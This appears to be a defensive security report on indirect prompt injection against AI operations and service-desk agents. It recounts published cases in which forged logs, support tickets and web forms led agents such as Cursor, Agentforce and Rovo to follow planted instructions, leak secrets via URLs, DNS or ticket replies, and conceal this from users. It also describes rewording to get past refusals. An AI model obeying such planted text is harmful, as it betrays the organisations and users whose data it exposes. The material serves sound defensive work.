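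The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the trials, though the researchers' count of 20 failed runs implies 89%. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. The choice between ReAct and Flash made little difference. The success rate was lowest against Flash running on GPT-4.1, at 82.2%. Downgrading a service was the most successful goal, at 93%, and Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to its resemblance to an ordinary repair.

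The attack's success rate depended more on the application than on the agent design. The hotel site recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, and the codes that replace spaces and punctuation in those addresses garbled the forged text. The success rate there was 82%, compared with 97% for the social network. The online shop collected so much telemetry beyond outsiders' influence that the agent sometimes never came across a forged record. The attack still succeeded in 92% of trials there, even though only about one request in eighteen left a trace.

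Agents that ran on a schedule rather than in response to an alert were only a little safer. In a smaller test with Flash on GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why the explanation works when the order fails

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ordinary prompt injection. They took ten stock phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", attached a harmful repair to each, and sent them by the same route to the pairing that had been easiest to fool. They also switched off the optional safeguards around the model so that nothing would block the phrases before the agent saw them. None of the attempts worked. The agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures in just over half, and ignored the text in most of the rest.

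The agent's task probably explains this difference. An order to abandon the task conflicts with what the agent is doing, and model makers train models to resist such orders. A false diagnosis fits the task, because the agent is looking for a cause and a repair. The log offers both, so the agent can skip the rest of the investigation. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, a system takes a shortcut that meets its stated objective but not the intended one, and in this case the shortcut comes from the attacker.

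Tenet's forged Sentry reports worked similarly, by presenting a command as a recommended resolution. But a false diagnosis can work without a command or the attacker's own software. It could lead an agent to downgrade a service to an old database version that is genuine and comes from its maker's official site, but has a vulnerability the attacker knows how to exploit. A rule that stops agents from running unknown programs would not prevent this.

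Prompt-injection detectors don't help much either. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the forged diagnoses, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text. They look for text meant to take over a model, and a claim that a server is out of date doesn't resemble that. All the attacks failed when the agent read neutral placeholders in place of the fields that outsiders could write to.

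An approval step helps only if the approver knows something the agent doesn't. An engineer who sees a proposed downgrade, a reason for it and a correct version number has little cause to object, particularly at night during an alarm. Pasquini and colleagues designed the repairs to look reasonable to people too, but didn't test them on anyone. A sceptical engineer who saw the raw log line might ask why an error message about an unknown user contains advice on upgrading the server, but the agent's tidy summary of that line doesn't look odd.

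The 90% figure measures how often the agent recommended the attacker's repair, whether or not any machine was damaged. Another model judged whether each recommendation matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The agents were research designs running on demonstration applications, and both models are now old. GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o, which Pasquini and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are safer, so current models may do better still.

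The set-up also favoured the attacker because the applications had no real fault. When the agent looked for a cause, the only alternative to the forged one was the correct explanation, that someone was sending junk requests. During a real outage, there would also be evidence of a real fault for the agent to weigh against the forged cause.

These agents were not especially good at finding real causes. On twelve genuine tasks from AIOpsLab, Flash and GPT-4.1 together succeeded in about half of the runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 82% of trials in which the agent accepted a false diagnosis, but the gap is worrying. An agent that struggles to find the real cause may be more likely to accept an answer it finds in the logs.

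### Google's log assistant

The log attack that reached a commercial product predates the AIOps study. Tenable, a security company, found it in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant that answers questions about a customer's systems on Google Cloud and summarises their logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) explains that an outsider could put instructions in the User-Agent header of a web request. Google Cloud logged the header, as it should. When the customer later asked a question that made Cloud Assist read the logs, it followed the instructions.

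The customer could ask a harmless question, such as which cloud function had run last, and get an answer containing a phishing link that appeared to come from Google's assistant. The instructions were hidden unless the customer expanded the details of the log entry.

Tenable also warned that an attacker might use Gemini's connections to other services to take unauthorised actions. This claim is weaker than the one about the link, since the advisory says only that attackers "may" do this. The target was Tenable's own, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* quotes the researchers as having attacked "a mock victim's Cloud Function", so no real customer was affected. SecurityWeek reported that this and two related attacks required little to no social engineering, which is fair for getting the text into the log, although the attacker still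 had to persuade someone to click the phishing link.

Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a bounty in February and declared it fixed on 5 March 2025. Tenable published its advisory on 19 March and rated the risk as medium. Most people heard about the problem only on 30 September, when Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) presented it together with flaws in Gemini's search and browsing features.

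Google's fix was to show links in all log summaries as written-out addresses instead of clickable phrases. This removes the most convenient way of exploiting the flaw and makes the summaries little less useful, because they rarely need links. However, the published fix doesn't stop the assistant from reading the header, and it wouldn't prevent a false diagnosis in plain words, such as a summary that blames an outage on the wrong component, which can do damage without a link.

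Tenable got a commercial assistant to follow instructions in a log, while the AIOps study by Pasquini and colleagues found that research agents mostly resisted such instructions. The models, prompts and tasks differed, and a summariser has less reason than an investigator to check whether a log line makes sense. The resistance of two OpenAI models therefore doesn't show that another team's assistant will resist too.

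Neither study attacked the agents of PagerDuty, Datadog, PostHog, New Relic or Dynatrace, and Tenet's tests went through Sentry. The risk for those five products is inferred from what outsiders can write and what the agents read. This is strong evidence that outsiders' text can reach the agents, but how often any of them would act on that text is unknown.

### Security logs and what agents remember

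Security teams have begun to use similar agents to sort intrusion alerts. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer readily to these agents, because they read much the same telemetry with much the same tools, but leave the testing to future work. A forged log could do more harm here than in operations, where it may lead an agent to break a service, because a security agent may dismiss a real break-in while it is happening.

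A security agent also has an adversary by definition. Manivannan and Alharthi, whose prototype investigates intrusions in cloud storage, argue in July 2026 that decoys make the problem worse. A decoy is a file or storage area with no legitimate use that a security team sets up to expose anyone who touches it. If the decoy accepts writes, an intruder can leave any text there and be fairly sure that a defender, or the defender's agent, will read it. Manivannan and Alharthi assume this in the system's design and don't present it as an attack that someone has carried out. The assumption is sensible, because every visitor to a decoy is a suspect and a defender wants to examine everything the visitor left.

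If an agent has memory, a forged record can affect its later investigations. PagerDuty says that every incident its SRE Agent takes part in adds to the agent's memory, which should speed up later investigations. If an incident was forged, the agent may remember the false diagnosis. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a related failure, which it calls authority collapse. When an agent condenses its notes, it may keep a claim but drop the warning about where the claim came from. For example, "An unverified alert blamed the database" becomes "the database was to blame". The paper cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

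In the same tests, storing a label with each memory to show how far its source could be trusted stopped the unauthorised actions that had followed. PagerDuty's agent may not have been among the systems tested, and it may already store such labels. Until a team knows whether its own agent does, a team that finds a forged alert has to rotate the key, delete the record and then check what the agent has learned from it.

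## Service-desk portals, support addresses and web forms

A paragraph of advice looks normal in a support ticket but out of place in a crash report or a server log, because programs normally write those. People write to a service desk to ask for something, and the staff look up whatever they need and reply. An agent that helps the staff therefore reads requests from strangers, is supposed to act on many of them, and can often reply directly to the sender.

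Between June 2025 and September 2026, security companies published six demonstrations of attacks through these channels, in products from Atlassian, Cursor, Supabase and Salesforce. Nobody has reported a real victim of these attacks.

### How a stranger's text gets in

An organisation can open its portal to anyone, let people register themselves with an e-mail address, or admit only the customers its staff have added. Self-registration proves only that the sender can read mail at some address, and anyone can set up a new address in a minute.

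Writing to a support address requires even less. The service-desk software turns each message into a ticket, with the subject line as the title and the body as the description, and adds later replies as comments. Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, calls its version Email-to-Case. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, lists Email-to-Case and the web form Web-to-Case as ways to put text into those records without logging in. Companies can't easily require a login, because some of the people who need help can't log in.

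Contact forms and lead forms, which collect details from possible customers, are easy to forget because the marketing department usually runs them and their submissions aren't called tickets. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature creates a form for outsiders such as conference attendees, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains. It saves each submission in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, alongside its accounts and deals. The form's description field holds up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is about 7,000 words, far more than a typical sales enquiry needs.

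Tickets can also include attachments with hidden text, such as white text on a white page in a PDF or hidden columns in a spreadsheet. A support engineer who opens the file won't notice this text, but software that extracts text for a model will usually pass on all of it. Not every connector reads attachments, but where one does, a team that screens only the description field leaves attachments open as a second way in.

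### How a ticket loses its sender

When a ticket arrives, its record shows the customer's address and the channel it came through. This information tends to disappear once the ticket moves to another system.

Suppose a customer of the web shop writes to the support address that a payment has failed. Zendesk opens a ticket in the customer's name, and an integration copies it to Jira, where the developers work. Jira may well list the reporter as the integration's own account or as the support engineer who started the copy. The customer's words are now the description of an internal issue. A team leader sets a priority and assigns the issue to a developer, who asks a coding agent to look at the day's tickets. The agent receives an issue with an internal reporter and number, a priority set by a colleague, and possibly no field that shows a stranger wrote the text.

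Nobody in this chain made a mistake. The integration did what the shop installed it to do, and the developer has no particular reason to ask where the description came from.

A summary can hide the origin even more thoroughly because it also replaces the customer's wording. If a support engineer has an assistant condense a long thread, the customer's theory about the fault may appear as a plain statement in the assistant's words. This is the "authority collapse" that Shah and Kathrotia describe in agents' memories.

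A link leaves the text where it was, and the agent follows the link to read it. A developer's issue might be marked "relates to" a customer's ticket, and an agent gathering background may open both. A rule that limits the agent to reading the engineering project helps only if the connector also applies it to linked items.

Open-source projects have this exposure even without copying, because strangers write directly in the tracker that the developers use. The Cline incident, for example, began with a public issue.

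### The ticket as a way out

In May 2025 Atlassian released an MCP server that lets agents summarise tickets, draft replies and sort requests in Jira Service Management, its service-desk product. A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the network security company Cato Networks used a support ticket to steal data through the server. They call the technique "Living Off AI" in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (2025).

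An outsider files a ticket that contains instructions. A support engineer then has an agent, in this case a Claude Sonnet model connected to Atlassian's server, process the ticket. The agent follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data that no customer should see, and writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it.

This case is important because of its exfiltration path. The data leaves in the service desk's normal reply to the person who filed the ticket. The agent doesn't fetch a web page or load an image from an unknown address, so a filter on outgoing web traffic has nothing to stop. Many service desks distinguish internal notes from replies the customer can see, so the leak depends on whether the agent can write customer-visible replies.

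Atlassian promises, in a description of the server that Willison quotes, that data stays secure and within its permissions. In a sense that was true here, since the engineer was allowed both to read the data and to answer the ticket.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* overstates the attack when it describes the attacker as "gaining full access". The attacker gets only the data that the engineer can reach and the agent copies. Waizel and colleagues don't give a success rate or say whether the engineer had to approve each of the agent's actions. If so, the approval screen would have shown internal data about to be copied into a customer's ticket, and an attentive engineer might have stopped it.

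They also describe a longer attack, which they did not carry out. An attacker takes over the e-mail account of a business partner, who has limited portal access, and files a request for a new feature. A product manager answers it with an automatic reply, which makes the agent add a comment to every open Jira issue. The comment links to a fake internal page, and when a tester clicks on it, malware infects the tester's machine. So many steps have to succeed that this is better read as a plan than as evidence. But it does show how an agent can make a stranger's text look like a colleague's. The comments would probably appear under the product manager's name, because the agent uses that person's login, and colleagues click on links from people they know.

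Neither Cato nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a fix by Atlassian, and Cato presents the problem as a pattern that is not specific to one vendor. Cato advises blocking, or raising an alarm on, any call in which an agent creates, adds or edits something through a remote connector, and it sells a product that enforces such rules. Blocking those calls would close the reply path, but it would also stop much of what people install Atlassian's server to do, so raising an alarm is more realistic.

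MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has since added the case as AML.CS0039. PromptRiskDB, which mirrors the catalogue, divides the case into eight steps.

### From a support address to a developer's machine

Cato's attacker had the same access as a support engineer's agent. On 1 August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that an attacker can also use a ticket to reach files on a developer's computer. In *AgentFlayer*, the victim uses Cursor with a Jira connector, and their company copies Zendesk tickets into Jira. The attacker only has to email the support address.

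Simakov ran Cursor in auto-run mode, which lets it use tools without the user's approval. Zenity Labs says this setting is common because approving every call is exhausting.

In her first test, she tried to extract secrets from the project's source code. When a ticket asked for API keys, Cursor declined and cited good security practice. She then referred to the keys by a harmless everyday name and described what one looks like. Cursor searched the code, found a login token and leaked it.

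In a second, harder test, Simakov put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud in her home folder, outside the project, and switched on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection. The setting did not prevent Cursor from reading external files. Cursor refused several attempts until she hid the request in an encoded troubleshooting note. It then found the credentials and prepared to send them. Simakov had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so Cursor waited for her approval and did not send them.

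Both tests fit what Pasquini and colleagues found with forged logs. A direct request for secrets failed, but the same request succeeded when it looked like part of the developer's task. The refusals also suggest that the model had learned to avoid certain words more reliably than certain acts. Willison writes only that Cursor follows the instructions in such a ticket "at least some of the time", and a handful of attempts by one researcher are too few to estimate a rate.

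Cursor could leak the secret by putting it in the URL of a web request to the attacker's site or by posting it as a comment on the Jira issue. Outsiders can't read the company's Jira, but many companies synchronise Jira and Zendesk in both directions, so the comment may be copied to Zendesk and from there reach the customer. Whoever set up the agent may not know about this synchronisation.

The developer would have had little chance to notice. According to Willison, the ticket also contained instructions for the agent to report only that a timeout had occurred and was now fixed.

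Zenity calls the attack "0click", but Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) makes clear that a developer still has to ask Cursor to handle the ticket. Security companies use the term loosely for agents, usually to mean that the victim only has to do ordinary work, not something unusual like opening a strange link. This looser meaning is still useful to defenders because it rules out training as a remedy, as developers can't be taught to stop working on tickets.

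Zenity reported this to Cursor on 27 June, and Cursor replied three days later. Cursor's team called it "a known issue" and said that MCP servers connected to untrusted sources present a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. It also recommended `.cursorignore`, which lists files the agent should not access. Cursor did not mention any change to the product in its reply.

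Willison thinks the advice about trusted content is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In this case the source was a company's own Jira, which is about as trustworthy as a data source gets, and a developer who reviewed the Jira server before installing it would find nothing about Zendesk. Cursor advises users to judge the connector, but the risk depends on who wrote each record, and the ticket no longer shows who sent it by the time the agent reads it. The ignore list is more practical, but Cursor recommends it for secrets stored in a repository, and the second test took its credentials from elsewhere. Zenity calls the list a best-effort control.

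Snyk Labs reports that the Jira connector only brought in the ticket, while Cursor read the files and made the web request with its own built-in tools. A check that looked only at the connectors a user had installed would therefore have missed the danger. Snyk's own scanner worked this way at the time, and Snyk then extended it.

### A reader with more rights than the support staff

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on Supabase, which hosts databases for applications. Here the service desk was part of the application itself, so its database held the tickets in one table and secret integration tokens in another.

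The database's access rules let support staff read and answer tickets but not see the tokens, and let the outsider see only their own conversation. But the developer's agent, again Cursor, was connected through Supabase's MCP server with a service role, a login that bypasses the rules for individual rows.

The outsider filed a ticket containing a message meant for the coding agent. Support staff could not expose the tokens by reading the message because they had no access to them. Later the developer asked Cursor to show the open tickets. Cursor read the message, fetched the tokens and inserted them into the ticket as a new reply, which the outsider could read in the application.

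A team that had examined only its support desk would have found it safe, because the ticket became dangerous when someone outside the support team read it with greater access rights. The risk from any ticket table therefore depends on which of its readers has the most access, and that reader may be a developer's agent that looks at tickets once a month.

Supabase recommends read-only connections, and it began wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to obey text inside them. The warning makes the model less likely to obey, but Tenet's experience with warnings in prompts gives little reason to rely on it. A read-only connection is better, because an agent that can't insert a row can't post the tokens in a reply to the ticket. It can still read them, though, and in Cursor it could send them out through the web access that Simakov used.

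### Salesforce's lead form, before and after the fix

Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building agents that work with CRM records. Researchers have extracted data from it through public forms at least three times, twice after Salesforce had introduced a control meant to prevent this.

In an early demonstration at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury attacked Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, with customer cases that anyone could submit through Web-to-Case or Email-to-Case. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that such a case looks harmless and has no effect until a sales representative asks something like "What are my latest cases?". The assistant then reads the case and follows the instructions in it. The attack rerouted customer contacts through the attacker's domain. The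 assistant altered a record rather than leaking data, so the harm would have come when someone next wrote to a customer.

Noma Security found the first leak, which it named ForcedLeak, and reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10. An outsider put instructions in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, a query that The Hacker News (2025) describes as routine. The agent read the description, collected data about other leads and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser then tried to load the image.

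Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which sites a page may load things from, should have prevented this. But the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the browser would allow requests to whoever registered it next. Willison recounts that the researchers registered the domain and saw the lead data arrive in their server logs.

Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the list and introduced a second control, called Trusted URLs. Before the Salesforce web app shows an agent's answer, it removes every web address that isn't marked as trusted, according to PromptArmor, another AI security company. The Content Security Policy limits what the browser may load, while Trusted URLs limits which addresses the agent's answer may contain. An image link to an unknown server should therefore be removed before the browser can load it.

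Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September and publication to 25 September 2025. Salesforce told Hackread that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs", which is accurate, since they restricted only the agent's output. The agent still read whatever strangers wrote in the form, and that text could still lead it to query other records. Salesforce Ben reports that Noma also told customers to search their existing leads for odd submissions, because a planted lead stays in the database after the patch.

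In April 2026 Capsule Security reported that attackers could use public forms to make Microsoft's Copilot Studio and, once again, Salesforce's Agentforce leak data. Both companies issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies this as real harm and says that someone exploited the flaws in practice. But its machine-written summary describes a discovery by researchers, so the entry is weak evidence of an actual attack.

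Zenity reported the next leak in June 2026 and called it SalesBleed. Like ForcedLeak, it began with a Web-to-Lead form and an agent that later processed the lead. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the planted text contained instructions to look up company names and deal sizes. Zenity points out that an attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

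Zenity got the data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numeric address behind a site's name. When a computer looks up a name that nobody has looked up before, the query reaches the name server of the domain's owner. If the first part of the name consists of stolen data, the owner can read the data in the query. No page or image has to load, so a browser that refuses to load an image may still have leaked the data if it looked up the name first.

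Trusted URLs should still have removed the address from the agent's answer, but it didn't. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the DNS technique evaded the redaction but doesn't explain how. Salesforce responded by fixing a "URL redaction bypass", so the address probably appeared in a form that some other program recognised as an address and the filter didn't. An attacker can get past any filter of this kind by finding one form that it misses and a later program treats as a web address.

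三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports a variant of SalesBleed in which the attacker could have Agentforce post phishing messages in the company's Slack without taking any data out. The messages would come from the company's own agent, in a channel where employees don't expect strangers.

Infosecurity Magazine describes SalesBleed as needing no interaction from the victim. The agent still has to process the lead, which it might do automatically during normal operations or because a salesperson asked. In ForcedLeak, an employee's query triggered the attack. The two differ more in how the company has configured the agent than in the attack itself.

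Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August 2026 and Zenity published on 24 September, so customers were protected for five weeks before the details came out, which is how disclosure should work. But this fix, like the first, only addresses how data leaves. Salesforce can make such a fix centrally for all its customers, which is more than Cursor offered. A customer can reduce the damage from the next bypass by giving the agent access to less data. An agent that sorts new enquiries has little need for the deal sizes of existing accounts.

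### Rovo and the switch for web search

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira, its documentation product Confluence and anything else a customer connects. On 5 August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how hidden instructions could make Rovo send out tickets and documents. In the demonstration, the victim uploaded a file containing the instructions and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. PromptArmor argues that the source of the instructions makes no difference and names support tickets as another possible source. An attack through support tickets would likely work, since Rovo has to read tickets to organise them, but PromptArmor did not demonstrate one. The nearest service-desk equivalent to the demonstration would be an employee giving Rovo a customer's attachment.

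Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the user had asked. It then added what it found to a URL on the attacker's site and opened that URL with its web page retrieval tool. The attacker read the data in the site's logs. The user got reasonable suggestions for the tickets and would find no trace of the theft when returning to the chat later.

PromptArmor found that Rovo could still open web pages after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting removed the search tool but left the one that opens results, which accepted addresses that Rovo had composed itself. It would be safer for the tool to open only addresses that came from the search results or the user, because an attacker can't fill those with data that Rovo finds later. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Atlassian's documentation doesn't make clear whether the setting should cover such requests,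 and that nobody has independently reproduced the bypass.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News objects that the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file and ask it for something, and says the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Rovo sends the data without asking for approval. That reading is fair, but the missing approval step is still a serious flaw.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number two days later. PromptArmor followed up in June and again in late July, heard nothing more, and published its findings. On 8 July, Atlassian had fixed a different vulnerability in Rovo, which Varonis had found and named RovoBlast. It allowed a prepared link to load instructions into the chat as soon as a signed-in employee clicked on it. According to The Hacker News, neither company's disclosure indicates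 whether that fix affected the attack path PromptArmor had reported. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the fix, and no later fix has been confirmed.

Rovo is on by default for everyone on Atlassian's paid plans from Standard upwards, but customers can limit which apps and groups may use it. However, if a site runs several products from the Jira family, blocking Rovo in one of them leaves its search and chat available as long as any of the others still has it. A company that blocks Rovo for its service desk but not for its developers may therefore still have search and chat available without realizing it.

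### The six cases compared

| Case | Outsider's way in | What a person had to do | Access the agent held | Exfiltration path | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira Service Management, June 2025 | Support ticket | Have an agent process the ticket | The support engineer's | Reply in the ticket | None reported |
| Cursor with Jira, August 2025 | E-mail to a support address, copied into Jira | Ask Cursor to handle the ticket, with auto-run on | Source code and the developer's local files | Web request, or a comment that synchronises back | None; advice to connect only trusted content |
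| Supabase, July 2025 | Support ticket in the customer's application | Ask Cursor to show open tickets | The whole database | Reply in the ticket | Read-only connections recommended; warnings around query results |
| Agentforce, ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Web-to-Lead form | Ask about the lead | CRM records | Image address on a lapsed domain | Domain recovered, list corrected, Trusted URLs added |
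| Agentforce, SalesBleed, September 2026 | Web-to-Lead form | Nothing unusual; the agent processes the lead | CRM records within reach of its query tool | DNS lookup | Redaction bypass closed on 18 August 2026 |
| Rovo, August 2026 | File that the user uploads; tickets suggested but not shown | Upload the file and make a request | Whatever the user can see in Jira, Confluence and connected apps | Web request | None confirmed |

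The two Salesforce fixes are the only confirmed repairs in the table, and both work by controlling web addresses. This can't help with the first three cases, where the data could leave in an ordinary comment or reply. A list of trusted sites wouldn't stop such a message, because the company itself delivers it. For those cases, a team has to decide whether an agent that has read internal data may write anything a customer can see and, if so, who reads the reply before it goes out.

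## Listing every place where an outsider can write

A company with a website probably has several of the inputs described so far, but often has no list of them. A security team can draw up that list before it knows anything about the company's agents, because whether an outsider can write to a system doesn't depend on who reads it. The team can make one list by examining the company's own sites, apps and code as an outsider would, and another by checking the administration pages of every product that takes in records. The two lists rarely agree, and inputs that appear on only one are as useful to know about as those that appear on both.

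### Starting outside

The team opens each of the company's sites in a browser, without logging in, and uses the developer tools to see where the page sends data. This works better than reading the source code, because the key is visible in the running page but may not be in the code. A build script can insert it when it produces the page. Segment, a Twilio product that passes website data to other services, keeps the DSN in its own settings, where Twilio notes that a customer can change it without touching any code.

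The tester should check the checkout, login and error pages as well as the home page, since they may load different scripts. The tester should also accept cookies, because some monitoring starts only after that.

For mobile apps, the team unpacks the released version and any older versions that customers still use. Sentry recommends building apps so that the DSN can change without an update, but concedes this isn't always practical. An old version may therefore still report with a key that the current version no longer contains.

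The search for keys in public repositories should cover their whole history, since a key deleted from a file remains in earlier versions. It should also cover gists, the code snippets people share on GitHub. Anyone who has the address of a "secret" gist can open it.

A person with a private e-mail address has to test the forms, portals and mailboxes, because a registration page may accept an employee's address and reject a stranger's, or the reverse. The tester tries to register at each portal and notes what it requires. Support addresses appear on contact pages, invoices and app-store listings. The tester also replies to an automatic order confirmation, because the reply may open a ticket.

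### Starting inside

The same inputs look different from the administration pages:

- In Sentry, each project's Client Keys page shows its DSNs. The documentation speaks of one DSN per project, but Sentry's *Create a New Client Key* describes how to add further keys, each with an optional name and a limit on how many errors it accepts. The team should therefore list keys, not projects.
- In the alerting service, each service has its own integrations and keys.
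- Chat and ticketing systems have a page of incoming webhooks.
- The service desk has a setting for who may use the portal and a list of addresses that create tickets.
- The mail server has forwarding rules and aliases. A rule that sends a general enquiries address on to the ticket system may not appear anywhere in the service desk.
- The CRM system has its web forms.
- Web servers, load balancers and cloud storage have no ingest keys for visitors, so the team lists which logs they keep and which fields of a visitor's request those logs record.

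A list made this way goes out of date quickly. Sentry's connector can create DSNs, so an agent may add a new key when a developer asks it to set up monitoring for a new service. If nobody names the key, Sentry generates a name that doesn't show what the key is for. The connector can also list a project's DSNs, which makes the check easier to repeat.

### Matching the two lists

A team that looks only from outside will miss anything that doesn't appear on a public page. Mail rules and webhooks seldom do, and a leaked key may be in a contractor's repository or a public build log that the team never thought to check. A visitor also can't tell what the server writes to its logs.

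The administration pages don't cover accounts that the team can't log in to. They also don't cover an old custom contact form that writes messages straight to a database, because the form has no vendor. They show that a key exists, but not where people have published it.

If a key found outside matches nothing inside, the company is sending data to an account the team doesn't know about, and finding that account's owner comes first. A key found only inside might belong to a server, no longer be in use, or have been missed by the outside search.

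In one check that uses both lists, the team copies the key values from the administration pages and searches its repositories, including their history, for those exact strings. This finds keys in any format and produces almost no false alarms. The team should search local copies, because pasting a private key into a web search box gives it to whoever runs the search engine.

### What secret scanners cover

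A secret scanner may miss some of these places, though many teams will assume that it has already listed them. Secret scanners search code for strings that look like credentials, and GitHub runs one on every public repository automatically and for free. They mostly find the kinds of key for which they have a pattern, and they have patterns for only some ingest keys. The table compares GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns*, as it stood in April 2026, with GitLab's *Detected secrets*.

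| Key | Pattern at GitHub | Rule at GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry DSN | No | No |
| PagerDuty integration key | No | No |
| Datadog client token | No | No |
| Datadog server API key | Yes, but GitHub alerts only Datadog | Yes |
| New Relic browser key | No | Yes |
| PostHog project API key | No | Yes |
| Slack incoming webhook | Yes | Yes |

GitHub's list has four entries for Sentry, but all are authentication tokens, which give the holder access to an account, not DSNs. Sentry's *GitHub secret scanning notifications* (2025) announced a partnership in which GitHub reports exposed tokens to Sentry and Sentry e-mails the customer. The announcement names user and organisation tokens but not DSNs. A detector described in GitGuardian's *Sentry Org Auth Token* also looks for organisation tokens.

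Scanner makers have a decent reason to skip DSNs. When a user on Sentry's forum asked why the company didn't advise people to keep the DSN private, the reply was that this "would be conflicting messaging", since a website can't hide its DSN. A scanner that flagged every DSN would mostly report keys that their owners had published on purpose.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GitLab has rules for New Relic's browser key and PostHog's project key, which also ship in web pages, while neither scanner looks for PagerDuty's integration key, which is supposed to be private. The scanners probably leave it out because code is full of harmless 32-character strings that look just like it.

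Some products treat the DSN as a secret. SailPoint's *Sentry DSN* says the DSN contains credentials, explains where to revoke it, and tells investigators to check Sentry for unusual patterns of error reports.

For the server API key in the Datadog row, GitHub reports an exposed key to Datadog but shows nothing in the repository's own security tab, so a team that relies on that tab will never see the key. GitHub sends these reports only for public repositories and gists, so nobody gets an alert about a key exposed in a private repository.

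A scanner's coverage also depends on its version. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for the hosted service and 478 for one release of the server that companies run themselves. An older release has no Sentry patterns, so a clean report from it doesn't rule out Sentry secrets.

Teams can fill some of the gaps with custom rules. GitHub accepts custom patterns, and GitLab's *Customize pipeline secret detection* explains that customers can add their own secret types. A DSN has a distinctive form, so a rule for it is simple to write. The rule's findings belong in the inventory rather than the queue for leaked credentials, because most will be keys the company meant to publish.

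A rule for PagerDuty's key would produce too many false alarms to be useful. GitLab's generic detection, a beta feature of its most expensive plan, tries to avoid this problem by checking the text near a value, such as a label containing the word "token". But it skips documentation, including setup guides, where people are likely to paste integration keys. By default, it also shows only high-confidence findings. Searching for the exact key values is more reliable, at least for accounts the team knows about.

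One GitLab rule covers the incoming email token, which people may not think of as an ingest key. The token is part of a private email address that turns messages into issues. Anyone who learns the address can file an issue under the name of the employee it belongs to, so the issue looks internal.

### What to record for each input

An inventory entry needs seven fields.

The owner is a named person or role who knows what the input is for and can switch it off. "The web team" is too vague if nobody on the team has the password needed to do that.

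For each place, the list should record who can actually write there, rather than who the company meant to allow. For example, a portal meant for trade customers is open to everyone if it accepts any e-mail address.

The identity check is what the system verifies about the sender before it accepts a record. With a published key or a confirmation link, the system verifies little or nothing. The company comes close to knowing who wrote the text only when staff approve each account individually.

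A free-text field is any field in which the sender chooses the words. This includes names, which are easy to forget, such as the display name on an e-mail or the names of context entries in a crash report. If a form offers a fixed choice, such as a drop-down list of products, the team should check that the server rejects any other value, because an outsider can send the request without using the page.

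Length limits restrict how much an outsider can write in one record, but an outsider can sometimes split a longer text across several fields or records.

Retention is how long the record stays where a person or an agent could still find it.

The last field lists the other systems that receive a copy. It should also record whether each copy shows the original sender, because copies often don't, as when a Zendesk ticket is copied into Jira. Copies also have their own retention periods, so the text may remain in those systems after the original is deleted.

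### Inputs that teams forget

The list starts with old projects. When a company takes down a campaign site, the site's DSN works until somebody revokes it, and a web archive may still have the page with the DSN in it. Nobody reads that project's errors any more, but a request for all unresolved errors in the account might still return them.

Staging sites, the copies where developers test changes, often use the same monitoring as the real site and sometimes the same keys. Their forms may also write into the real ticket system. A tester will find few of these sites by following links from the home page, but the company's own domain records list most of them.

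Acquired companies bring their own accounts, under another domain and on another credit card. The finance department's list of software payments is a better place to find these accounts than the company's login system, because they may not be connected to it. Free plans appear in neither, so the team has to ask the people who ran the acquired company's website.

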